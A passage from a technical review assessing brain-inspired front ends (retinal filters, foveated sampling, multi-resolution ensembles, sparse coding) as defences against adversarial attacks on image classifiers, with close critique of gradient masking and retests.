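| EVNet | 72.0% | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 42.7 |

The full front end raises the score of a PRIME-trained network by 6.2 points, and EVNet with PRIME has the highest score in the study. Separately, the front end adds 9.3 points to ResNet50's score and PRIME adds 9.7. Together they add 15.9 points rather than 19, so Piper and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the gains as additive.

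EVNet is about three points better than ResNet50 on corruptions without PRIME but only 0.6 points better with it, so augmentation supplies most of the front end's benefit on corruptions. EVNet's remaining advantage is mainly in accuracy under weak attacks, which PRIME does little to improve. Most of that advantage also comes from the V1 block. Adding the retina and LGN to a PRIME-trained VOneNet raises accuracy under attack by two points, lowers clean accuracy by two, and barely changes accuracy under corruptions and domain shift.

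This weakens the practical case for the subcortical stage when there are no adversarial attacks. *Building an AI that "sees" like we do* (2025), from the Champalimaud Foundation, where Marques works, describes a project to test whether EVNets can handle medical scans from different manufacturers' machines. EVNets would need to outperform a network trained with suitable augmentation and no front end.

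Piper and colleagues tested adversarial training only on an ordinary ResNet50, not on EVNet. If LGN-like processing removes perturbations that adversarial training does not, combining the two should protect against deliberate attacks at 4/255 better than adversarial training alone.

An LGN model can also influence training without becoming part of the finished network. In *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Bansal and Kancharla use one to guide the network's gradients towards structurally relevant features of the image. Their method also includes a term that rewards stability under noise so, as with EVNet, it is unclear how much of the robustness comes from the LGN model. Testing this would require keeping the noise term and replacing the LGN model with an ordinary edge filter.

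## Filters and sampling modelled on the retina

The retina does more than the centre-surround filtering and gain control modelled in EVNet. Neighbouring photoreceptors exchange electrical current, which evens out their signals. The retina also samples the scene finely at the centre of gaze and coarsely elsewhere, and small eye movements keep shifting the image across it. Researchers have turned each of these features into a defence. Some of the reported gains are far larger than EVNet's, with up to 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget. However, the largest gains mostly disappeared under attacks designed against the whole defence.

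### A filter of coupled photoreceptors

Gap junctions are channels that connect neighbouring cells directly, so current flows from the cell at the higher voltage to the one at the lower. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulate a grid of photoreceptors connected in this way, with one cell per pixel, and place it in front of an ordinary CNN. The voltage Vᵢ of cell i follows the equation

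c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L (Vᵢ − E_L) + Σⱼ g_gap (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here c is the cell's capacitance, and the leak conductance g_L sets how strongly the voltage returns to its resting value E_L. The sum runs over up to four neighbouring cells, and g_gap is the conductance of each gap junction. The current Iᵢ depends on the pixel's brightness.

If the input stays constant, the voltage settles where the left side is zero. For a cell with four neighbours, this gives

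Vᵢ = (g_L E_L + Iᵢ + g_gap Σⱼ Vⱼ) / (g_L + 4 g_gap)

Each cell settles at a weighted average of its own input and its neighbours' voltages. Yue and colleagues set the leak conductance (g_L) to 1.4 nanosiemens and illustrate the filter with gap junctions (g_gap) of 5 nanosiemens, so the four neighbours together have a weight of 20/21.4, or 93%. The filter most strongly reduces a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel like a chessboard. It leaves this pattern at g_L / (g_L + 8 g_gap), or about 3%, of the strength of an even change in brightness that started at the same size.

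The filter is close to an ordinary blur. The full simulation adds a response to light that rises and fades over 300 milliseconds. The CNN receives each cell's peak voltage, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Yue and colleagues tested the filter on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 with three standard CNNs. They attacked the networks with FGSM, using a step of 0.015, or about 4/255, and with 30-step PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, just under the usual 8/255. They also trained versions on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully white or black.

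| Network behind the filter | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, trained on noise | PGD, trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.9% | 47.5% | 75.7% | 83.1% |
| VGG19 | 70.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Inception V3 | 56.0% | 43.6% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

When JPEG compression or coarser pixel values replaced the filter, accuracy was about 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. An unattacked network without a filter scores about 89%, so the noise-trained Inception V3 seems to lose only four points at a nearly standard perturbation budget, without adversarial training.

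In the last two columns, two of the three noise-trained networks did better under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD took 30 steps and had twice the budget. This is a reason to suspect gradient masking, since a single-step attack beating an iterative one is a common symptom of it.

### Which gradients the attack used

The cause is the attack procedure. Yue and colleagues computed the perturbation by feeding the clean, unfiltered image to the CNN. They then filtered the adversarial image and recorded whether the CNN classified it correctly. The attacker knew all the CNN's weights but did not account for the filter.

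This weakens the attack in two ways. The gradients are computed on a sharp image, but the CNN was trained on blurred ones, so they may not reflect how it responds to blurred input. The filter then averages away most of the pixel-to-pixel variation in the perturbation. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that a strong blur removes perturbations designed without taking it into account.

The attacker also overlooked JPEG compression and coarser pixel values, but these change the image less than a strong blur. An adversarially trained network has no filter to overlook, so it faced a true white-box attack. The filter scored higher than adversarial training, but because of this difference the results can't show that it is more robust.

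Yue and colleagues also tested the filter against attacks that use gradients computed through it. To obtain these gradients, they rewrote the simulation as an equivalent recurrent network with 600 layers, one for each half-millisecond. FGSM and PGD succeeded using these gradients, and the filter's benefit was lost. The perturbations looked like those that fool an unprotected network. Yue and colleagues concede that the gap junctions probably "mask the true gradient".

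In their introduction, Yue and colleagues describe this as letting the gradient through the filter during training. But the filter's parameters are fixed, so the CNN learns the same thing either way, and only the information available to the attacker changed. They also suggest that the visual system may gain protection from having no feedback connection from the cortex to the retina. The lack of a connection would not stop an attacker, because anyone who knows the membrane equation can copy the filter and differentiate the copy.

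The result also undermines the paper's explanation of why the filter works. PGD's path stayed within a small region around the image, and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, needed more than ten times as many steps as it did against other defences. Yue and colleagues infer that the filter places each image at the bottom of a deep well in the network's representation that attacks can't escape. But an attack that follows the gradients of the wrong function would also wander. When the attack used gradients computed through the filter, the closed region around each image no longer formed.

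A blur may still give some real protection against small perturbations. Showing that the gap junctions are responsible would require attacking the network through the filter and comparing the filter with a Gaussian blur of the same width, a control that Yue and colleagues did not include.

### A front end that masks gradients without any biology

The filter in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* is unrelated to the retina, but it produced even more impressive figures for a similar reason. It is a convolutional denoiser with a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients flow. The researchers put it in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser. They used a learning rate of around one millionth and trained for at most one epoch, far less than adversarial robustness usually requires.

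On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier and a budget of 8/255, they measured the following accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy with the front end |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 50-step PGD | 88% |
| Gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack | 75% |
| Square Attack | 1% |
| PGD with the front end left out of the gradient | 0% |

Without the denoising front end, PGD reduced the same classifier to 0% accuracy. The denoiser therefore added no robustness and only made the gradients useless. It is differentiable and deterministic, so a reader could not have predicted this gradient masking from the architecture.

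The successful attack in the last row ignored the front end when computing gradients, much as Yue and colleagues' unsuccessful attack did. The attack in the last row succeeded because the denoiser hardly changes the image, so a perturbation designed for the classifier alone still works after denoising. Yue and colleagues' gap-junction filter changes the image a great deal, so an attacker has to account for it. Attackers therefore need to check how much a front end changes the image before ignoring it.

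*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that Square Attack revealed the single model's weakness, but that picking at random from three such models for each query was enough to defeat the attack. With classifiers that had been adversarially trained at 2/255 behind the front ends, the group of three scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, well above the best genuine result on RobustBench. Adversarial examples made for the classifiers without their front ends reduced this to 18.2%.

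### Sampling more finely at the centre of gaze

The retina's colour-sensitive cells, the cones, are densest at the fovea, the small central region that people point at whatever they look at. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) imitate this in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* by resampling the image around a fixation point, with sampling points that become rapidly sparser with distance. The result has as many pixels as the original, but the centre is magnified and the edges are compressed, as through a fisheye lens. The network classifies the image from five fixation points and averages the scores.

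A second model imitates the range of receptive-field sizes in V1. It cuts four squares, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, around the same fixation point and shrinks the larger three to 40 × 40, so the smallest keeps its full detail while the largest shows most of the image coarsely. Each square goes to its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the branches' outputs.

Reddy and colleagues compared a model with retinal sampling and a model with several field sizes against a standard ResNet and a model that averages over five ordinary crops. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 59.5% for the standard network, 61.3% with ordinary crops, 62.9% with retinal sampling and 56.3% with several field sizes. Retinal sampling is one of the few defences of this kind that don't reduce clean accuracy.

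The two models were up to 30 percentage points more accurate under PGD than the better of the two baselines for ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), depending on the dataset and the attack. On a subset of ten ImageNet classes, the retinal model kept 84% accuracy at 1.3/255, 60% at 2.6/255, 24% at 5.1/255 and 1% at 12.8/255. These figures come from a lenient test, in which an attack counted as successful only if the correct class dropped out of the network's top three. With ten classes, random guessing puts the correct class in the top three 30% of the time. On CIFAR-10, both models were consistently less robust than an adversarially trained network.

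Reddy and colleagues' attack was sound. They computed gradients through the resampling and ran several checks for gradient masking. PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at every perturbation budget, and a budget of 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero. The retinal model's advantage over the baselines stayed about the same when the number of PGD steps was raised from 5 to 20. On images that both networks had classified correctly, the retinal model kept 93% accuracy against adversarial examples made for the standard ResNet, but only 56% against direct attacks.

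Some of the other checks were limited. The comparison with a gradient-free boundary attack used only one image, and the BPDA comparison used two. The undefended ResNet kept 69% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small ℓ2 perturbations, so that attack was too weak to test the other models' robustness well. But the overall pattern, a real gain at small perturbation budgets that vanishes at larger ones, is the same as for VOneNet and EVNet.

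### Uneven sampling and ordinary blur

Sampling an image coarsely also blurs it, so blur could explain the gain. Reddy and colleagues tested several simpler models on the ten-class set with perturbations of up to 2.6/255. Shrinking and enlarging the image evenly made the network less robust than the baselines. A Gaussian blur helped slightly. Shrinking one large crop with a Gaussian filter helped more, but less than combining all four sizes. Dividing an ordinary network into branches did not help.

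These results suggest that the gain comes from uneven sampling rather than a general loss of detail. Averaging can't explain it either, because the model with ordinary crops also averages over five views. Reddy and colleagues suggest that distortion during training pushes the network towards larger features, which are harder to disturb. They did not test an equally strong distortion unlike the retina's, such as a fine ring around a coarse centre. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from training on warped images in general.

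They also speculate that their models begin to fail around or somewhat below the perturbation size that people start to notice, and so might explain part of human robustness. Their own inspection doesn't support a close match, because they began to see the perturbations at a budget of 0.2 to 0.5, whereas the models were already failing badly at 0.02 to 0.05.

Later work implements the fovea differently. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, leave the pixels in place but increasingly blur and desaturate the image with distance from a fixation point. They hypothesise that people become robust through constant exposure to poor-quality images in peripheral vision. Networks trained on such images were up to 25% more accurate on perturbed data than networks trained on the originals. This comparison can't separate the effect of a fovea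 from that of blur, so a network trained on evenly blurred, partly desaturated images would be a better control.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) applies foveation to the vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes each as a token. The model concentrates its computation on selected tokens. Across 12 adversarial attacks and a test with Gaussian noise, it was on average 27% more accurate than DeiT, a standard vision transformer. Neither network was adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with robust networks. Testing token selection also requires an attack designed for it, which replaces any yes-or-no decision about a token with a smooth approximation.

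### Four models under the same attack

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the attacks differ. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2022) tested Reddy and colleagues' retinal model alongside three others: VOneNet, a network with feedback connections, and a network trained to resemble recordings from mouse V1. The study attacked all four with AutoAttack's version of PGD at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25, 1, 4 and 8/255, adapting the attack where necessary. For each model, it also tested the same architecture with ordinary training and with adversarial training at 4/255 and 8/255.

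Robust accuracy was at least three points lower than the original papers had reported, with the largest drop for the feedback network. The brain-inspired models were about as accurate as the adversarially trained ones at the two small budgets, and sometimes more accurate, but they were much less accurate at 4/255 and 8/255. The small-budget comparison has the same weakness as VOneNet's original comparison, because the adversarially trained networks had trained against much larger perturbations.

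Machiraju and colleagues make a stronger claim about common corruptions, saying that the brain-inspired models handle them better than adversarially trained models do. The averages over 15 types of corruption only partly support this. The tests used ImageNet for VOneNet and CIFAR-10 for the other models.

| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4/255 | Brain-inspired version |
|---|---|---|---|
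| Retinal sampling | 66.9% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Feedback | 67.5% | 76.9% | 77.9% |
| Mouse V1 | 72.3% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| VOneNet | 38.1% | 31.1% | 38.2% |

Retinal sampling raised accuracy by nearly nine points over ordinary training but only matched adversarial training. Most of its gain came from images that had lost fine detail. It was more accurate than the ordinary network by an average of 17 points across the four kinds of blur and by 19 points on pixelated images, but by only about 2 points on the weather corruptions. Training on unevenly sampled images already exposes a network to much of this loss of detail.

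Machiraju and colleagues also removed progressively more fine detail from the test images. The brain-inspired models relied on a mixture of coarse and medium detail, while the adversarially trained models relied more on coarse detail alone. This could explain why adversarially trained models do badly on fog and low contrast, which mostly affect the coarse structure of an image.

### An ensemble of resolutions and layers

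*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made the most ambitious claim for a defence inspired by the retina. The eye constantly makes tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades, which are usually thought to stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust, because the brain classifies a stream of slightly different images rather than a single frame. Larger eye movements add variety by moving an object in and out of the sharp centre of vision.

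For CIFAR images, their network reduces the 32 × 32 picture to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 and enlarges each copy back to full size. It adds random noise to the original and the three copies, shifts them by up to three pixels, and slightly alters their contrast and colour. It then combines the four versions into a single input with 12 channels instead of the usual three.

The rest of the defence has no biological basis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that an attack on a network's final output barely affects the earlier layers. If an image of a dog fools the network into answering "car", a simple classifier that reads an intermediate layer will usually still answer "dog". They therefore attach such a classifier to every layer and combine the answers with a rule they call CrossMax. If Zₙₖ is the score that classifier n gives to class k, the rule is

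Aₙₖ = Zₙₖ − max over classes j of Zₙⱼ

Bₙₖ = Aₙₖ − max over classifiers m of Aₘₖ

scoreₖ = the third-highest value of Bₙₖ over all classifiers n

The subtractions stop any single classifier or class from dominating through unusually large scores. Taking the third-highest value prevents an attacker from succeeding by making one or two classifiers extremely confident in the wrong class. The idea comes from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

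Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet152 without adversarial training and tested it with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, using perturbations of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone gave 41% accuracy. Combining the layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to 72%, close to the record of 73.7%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the full ensemble scored 48%, against 43% for the best adversarially trained network.

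The 72% came from only 128 images, so it is uncertain by about eight points either way. The final accuracies of the simpler versions are also uncertain, because the paper's table lists lower accuracies for the individual stages of the attack, 22% against 41% for the multi-resolution network alone. The final figure is probably higher because it comes from a fresh draw of the noise, as with the noisy V1 models.

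As further evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed that attacks on their network produce recognisable pictures. An attack that turns a pear into an apple draws an edge that splits the fruit in two, whereas the same attack on an ordinary network would produce only noise. But these demonstrations allowed pixel changes of up to 128/255, so they don't rule out an inconspicuous perturbation that works at 8/255.

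### The retest and Fort's reply

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, found such perturbations for most images (*Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, 2024). The table compares the results, all at a nominal ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model and attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble, AutoAttack (Fort and Lakshminarayanan) | 72% | 48% |
| Ensemble in the retest, before the adaptive attack | 62% | 48% |
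| Ensemble in the retest, adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |
| Stronger ensemble, adaptive attack (Fort) | – | over 20% |
| Best adversarially trained network in 2024, AutoAttack | 74% | 43% |

Zhang and colleagues trace the gap to severe gradient masking caused by both the randomness and the CrossMax rule. The rule misleads gradient-based attacks because the third-highest score depends on only a few classifiers at once. A gradient step changes the scores of those few, others take their place in the ranking, and the next gradient points in a different direction. This effect, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described as an advantage of the rule, hinders a simple attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

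The 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Guessing on CIFAR-100 would score only 1%, so the 14% accuracy there may partly reflect real robustness, although it is only a third of what adversarial training achieves.

The first version of the retest also contained an error, which led it to report accuracies near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of up to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives the corrected figures. Measuring the distance between each final image and its original would have revealed the error.

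Fort then ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of the network. The model's preliminary accuracy on CIFAR-100 was more than 20%, but less than half of the 48% originally claimed. This figure is an upper bound because it comes from a single attack. The correction therefore restores some of the defence's robustness but not its advantage over adversarial training.

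Fort also questions what counts as a successful attack. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed two images that had fooled the ensemble within the perturbation budget, a house classified as a road and a sea classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people in the audience chose the same wrong answers as the model. Two images can't show how often this happens, but if it were common, some apparent failures would be reasonable responses to images that had really changed. A proper test would take a random sample of successful attacks, mix in unaltered images, and let people choose from all hundred classes. It would also need to include adversarially trained networks, since their robust accuracy would rise too if such cases no longer counted as failures.

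## Sparse coding of the input image before classification

A sparse front end keeps only the few dictionary elements that best describe an image, whereas the retinal front ends filter or resample it. Discarding the other elements is meant to remove most of the attacker's perturbation. The clearest theoretical argument for this defence comes from signal processing and does not use neuroscience.

### Why keeping few coefficients weakens an attack

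Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues set out the argument in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018). Their classifier multiplies each of an image's N pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to choose between two classes. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the most damaging attack is the FGSM step, which here follows the signs of the weights and shifts the total by

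Σᵢ wᵢ · ε sign(wᵢ) = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≈ εμN

Here μ is the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with the number of pixels.

The front end expresses the image x as a weighted sum of N fixed patterns, ψ₁ to ψ_N, which have unit length and are at right angles to one another. Marzi and colleagues use wavelets as the patterns. Each pattern's coefficient is its dot product with the image, ψₖ·x. For most images, a few coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero. The front end keeps the K largest, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image.

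Now assume that the attack does not change which K patterns survive. Only the part of the perturbation e that lies along those patterns reaches the classifier, and the shift becomes

Σ over the K kept patterns of (ψₖ·w)(ψₖ·e)

If the attacker ignores the front end, e is still ε sign(w). Marzi and colleagues treat the weights as independent random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative. When one term of the sum is multiplied out, the products that pair one pixel's weight with another pixel's sign therefore average to zero. The remaining products pair each weight with its own sign and add up to about εμ, because the squared entries of each pattern sum to 1. The K kept patterns therefore shift the total by about εμK instead of εμN, which makes the shift K/N times as large.

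An attacker who knows about the front end can do better by projecting the weights onto the kept patterns and following the signs of the result. The shift is then at most

ε Σₖ |ψₖ·w| · ‖ψₖ‖₁

The last factor is the sum of a pattern's absolute entries. It is small for a pattern that covers a few pixels and reaches √N for one that spreads evenly over the image. If this sum grows no faster than log N, the reduction is K/N times some power of log N. Localised patterns such as wavelets should therefore protect better than waves that span the whole image.

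An MNIST digit has N = 784 pixels. With K = 39 (about 5% of N), ε = 0.1, and normally distributed weights with an average absolute value of 1, the shift is 78.4 without the front end. The front end reduces this to 3.9 for an attacker who ignores it. If each kept pattern covers four pixels of its own, with entries of ±½, then ‖ψₖ‖₁ is 2 and an informed attacker can cause a shift of about 7.8. If the patterns spread over the whole image, the informed attacker can cause a shift of about 17.5, or 22% of the undefended shift.

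The K/N argument assumes that the attack does not change which patterns the front end keeps, and this assumption can fail. With the four-pixel patterns, the attacker can move any coefficient by up to 0.2. If an image has exactly K non-zero coefficients, the kept set is safe when the smallest of them exceeds 0.4, twice that amount. If the smallest is only 0.30, the attacker can lower it to 0.10 and raise a zero coefficient to 0.20, so that the front end keeps the false pattern and deletes the real one. The image then loses a piece of size 0.30 and gains a false one of size 0.20, whereas without the swap one coefficient would have changed by 0.20. Swaps are easier in real images, because the discarded coefficients do not start at zero. A smaller K makes swaps harder but also discards more of the image.

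The assumption of random weights is also questionable. A classifier that receives sparsified digits is trained mainly on the patterns that digits use, so its weights may concentrate on those patterns. If the weights lay entirely within the patterns that the front end keeps, the front end would remove nothing from an attack aligned with the weights. K/N describes an average over random classifiers, and a trained one may benefit much less from the front end.

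### Tests on handwritten digits

Marzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s and attacked it with a perturbation budget equivalent to 0.125 on the usual pixel scale. The attack reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. With a front end that kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, accuracy was 97.3% against an attacker who ignored the front end and 94.6% against one who accounted for it. The front end did not reduce accuracy on clean digits.

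Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*. Most units in such networks either pass their input on or output zero. A small perturbation switches few units between these two states, so the network behaves almost like a linear classifier close to any given image. In tests on a four-layer CNN that classified all ten digits, the front end, which kept 3.5% of the coefficients, lowered clean accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0% and raised accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 from 5.1% to 61.0%.

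They tried three substitutes for the gradient of the selection step: the identity, a projection onto the patterns kept for the current image, and a projection recomputed 20 times within each attack step to follow changes in the kept set. With 100 random restarts, these gave accuracies of 64.6%, 65.5% and 61.0%. Iterative attacks without restarts had left accuracy at about 75%, so the restarts mattered more than the choice of substitute. The overlap between the patterns kept before and after the attack was distributed almost identically for images that were still classified correctly and images that were not, so changes in the kept set alone don't explain the failures.

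MNIST is a poor dataset for showing that sparsity is responsible for robustness, because simpler preprocessing also works there. In earlier tests, rounding each pixel to black or white gave ordinary CNNs at least 64% accuracy on adversarial examples at the larger perturbation budget of 0.3.

### A learned dictionary with quantised codes

Wavelets are a fixed choice, whereas sparse coding in the sense of Olshausen and Field learns its patterns from images. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, built a front end for colour photographs around such a dictionary. A simpler version without randomness followed in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021). On CIFAR-10, the front ends work as follows:

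1. A standard algorithm learns 500 patterns from 4 × 4 colour patches of clean images, without class labels. A patch has only 48 values, so the dictionary is about ten times overcomplete. A typical patch should match a few patterns strongly, which allows the front end to discard the other matches cheaply.
2. At each of 15 × 15 overlapping positions, the front end computes the match between the patch and every pattern and keeps the T largest in absolute value. As in the K/N argument, this limits the directions in which a perturbation can act. T is 50 in the 2020 version and 15 in the main 2021 version.
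3. The 2020 version then drops 95% of the surviving matches at random, at test time as well as in training. If an attacker pushes a false pattern into the top T, it will usually disappear again.
4. The front end sets a match to zero unless it is at least three times the largest change the attacker could cause. It replaces every remaining match with its sign, +1 or −1, times a constant for that pattern. Small perturbations then cannot ride on top of large matches.
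5. A three-layer decoder turns the codes into an array the size of the original image, and a ResNet-32 classifies it. The decoder and classifier train together on clean, labelled images. The decoder does not have to reproduce the picture; it just allows a standard classifier to follow.

Bakiskan and colleagues compare keeping only the largest matches to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, and they compare random dropping to noise at synapses. But their front end computes each match separately. In full sparse coding, patterns compete to explain the patch, so one can stay inactive because a similar one already accounts for it. Recurrent circuits can implement this competition, but this front end has no such circuits.

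Quantisation removes the effect of many small changes but enlarges the effect of those that cross the threshold. For example, if a pattern is spread evenly over its 48 values, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the match by up to 0.22. With a threshold of 0.65, the attacker can't move a match of 0.90 or 0.40 across it. But a match of 0.80 can fall to 0.58 and drop out of the code, while one of 0.50 can rise to 0.72 and appear in the code at full strength. The budget is too small to turn +1 into −1.

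### Accuracy by norm

The table gives the results for the 2021 version. All four networks use ResNet-32 as the classifier. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability. Both adversarially trained networks used ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 during training.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
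| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.4% | 42.0% | 52.1% | 20.0% |
| TRADES | 75.2% | 42.9% | 51.4% | 21.2% |
| Sparse front end, T = 15 | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 47.1% |

The sparse front end is about five points less accurate than the adversarially trained networks under the ℓ∞ attack, but it is six to ten points more accurate on clean images and much more accurate under attacks in the other two norms. Its training uses no adversarial examples. If these figures held up, this would be the strongest case so far for a brain-inspired front end at a standard perturbation budget, since VOneNet and EVNet give almost no protection at that budget.

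For ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, the proper comparison would be with a network trained against all three norms at once, like the one Maini and colleagues built for MNIST. The ℓ1 attack may also be weak, because the paper describes each step as spreading its change over all pixels in proportion to the gradient, while the most efficient ℓ1 step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient.

Bakiskan and colleagues tried hard to attack the steps that have no useful gradient. In the backward pass, they replaced the quantisation with a smooth curve that rises near each threshold, which worked better than using the identity. For the selection step, they let gradients flow through the 2T largest matches, so the attack could also act on patterns just below the cutoff. They also averaged gradients over nearby points, which lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

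The number of random restarts had the largest effect. When the attack passed gradients through the T kept matches, accuracy was 46.9% after ten restarts and 38.4% after a hundred. A single run of 1,000 steps was a much weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 57.1%. The loss surface evidently has many places where an attack gets stuck, so more restarts might lower the ℓ∞ figure of 37.3% further. The two ways of passing gradients through the selection step, which gave 38.4% and 37.3%, may also fool different images, so combining them might lower accuracy too. Bakiskan and colleagues did not try this.

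Attacks without access to gradients did badly. One that estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time succeeded on 7% of images, compared with 100% against the adversarially trained networks. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that the estimate fails because single-pixel changes rarely alter the quantised code, and they acknowledge that this result doesn't show the defence is secure. They did not run AutoAttack, whose Square Attack changes whole patches and might cross the quantisation thresholds more easily. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a retest of either version of the defence.

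### A transfer attack that beats the white-box attack

The 2020 paper has the more revealing attack, which transfers adversarial examples from another model. A white-box PGD attack that averaged 40 gradients per step to deal with the randomness left 61.3% accuracy at 8/255, far above that of the adversarially trained networks. Bakiskan and colleagues then built a second model with the same encoder, a decoder trained to reproduce the image, and a newly trained classifier. Adversarial examples computed for this model reduced the original model's accuracy to 39.5%.

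The 22-point gap between the two attacks is a sign of gradient masking. The substitute helps because a decoder that reproduces the image makes the whole front end close to the identity function, so the attacker can skip the front end in the backward pass, as in BPDA. The original decoder's output does not resemble the image, and applying the same shortcut to it directly left accuracy at 79.5%, almost the clean level of 80.1%.

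Even 39.5% may be too high. The 2020 paper includes a variant with T = 1 and no random dropping, which scored 65.8% under the white-box attack and 39.4% under the transfer attack. The 2021 paper tested almost the same design with a hundred restarts, and the design scored 34.9% under the white-box attack alone. That paper does not report results for its front end under the transfer attack from a reconstructing decoder.

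On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 160 × 160 pixels, the 2020 front end kept 65.5% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 53.3% for PGD training and 59.5% for TRADES. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that the small number of training images, 9,469, may limit adversarial training. A shorter version of the paper, *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, describes the CIFAR-10 result as slightly worse than that of adversarial training.

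### Sparsity, quantisation or lost detail

The 2020 paper also removes one part of the encoder at a time and retrains the rest. The table also includes the T = 1 variant and three generic controls. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across the reported attacks.

| Version (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Clean | White-box attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete front end | 80.1% | 61.3% | 39.5% |
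| No threshold or quantisation | 81.7% | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| No random dropping | 76.9% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| No top-T selection | 65.7% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| T = 1, no random dropping | 81.5% | 65.8% | 39.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder trained with labels | 91.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary classifier with random dropping | 88.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Quantisation adds 23 points under the white-box attack but less than two under the strongest attack. Most of its apparent benefit is therefore gradient masking, even though it is the step with a mathematical guarantee.

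Random dropping adds about five points at T = 50, but the T = 1 variant does equally well without it. Imitating synaptic noise is therefore optional, at least in this design.

Selecting the largest matches makes the biggest difference, 16 points. But this ablation is hard to interpret, because the version without selection still drops 95% of all 500 matches at random, so it usually loses the strong ones. Its clean accuracy also falls by 14 points. A fairer test would adjust the dropping rate until the two versions had the same clean accuracy.

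Sparsity by itself does not protect a network. The sparse autoencoder keeps only 50 of 500 channels active, and it fails completely. It differs from the front end without quantisation in several ways, including random dropping. The most notable difference is that its filters are trained on class labels together with the rest of the network, while the dictionary is trained on unlabelled patches and then fixed. The dictionary is therefore a plausible source of the remaining robustness. Replacing it with random patches or random filters, with everything else unchanged, would show whether that robustness depends on learning the dictionary by sparse coding, but neither paper includes this control.

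The blur control only partly tests whether lost detail explains the robustness. Bakiskan and colleagues chose the blur's width (a standard deviation of 0.625 pixels) so that the blurred images would resemble the output of their reconstructing decoder. However, the blurred network has a clean accuracy of 91.6%, so blurring removed much less of the information a classifier uses than the front end did. The control rules out a slight blur as the explanation but does not test whether another crude encoding that lowered clean accuracy to 80% would provide similar robustness.

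### Stratified convolutional sparse coding

An earlier defence carried out the full optimisation that Bakiskan and colleagues skip. Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, rebuild the whole image from 64 small filters fᵢ and sparse maps zᵢ that specify where and how strongly each filter appears. In simplified form, the maps minimise

½ ‖x − Σᵢ fᵢ ∗ zᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖₁

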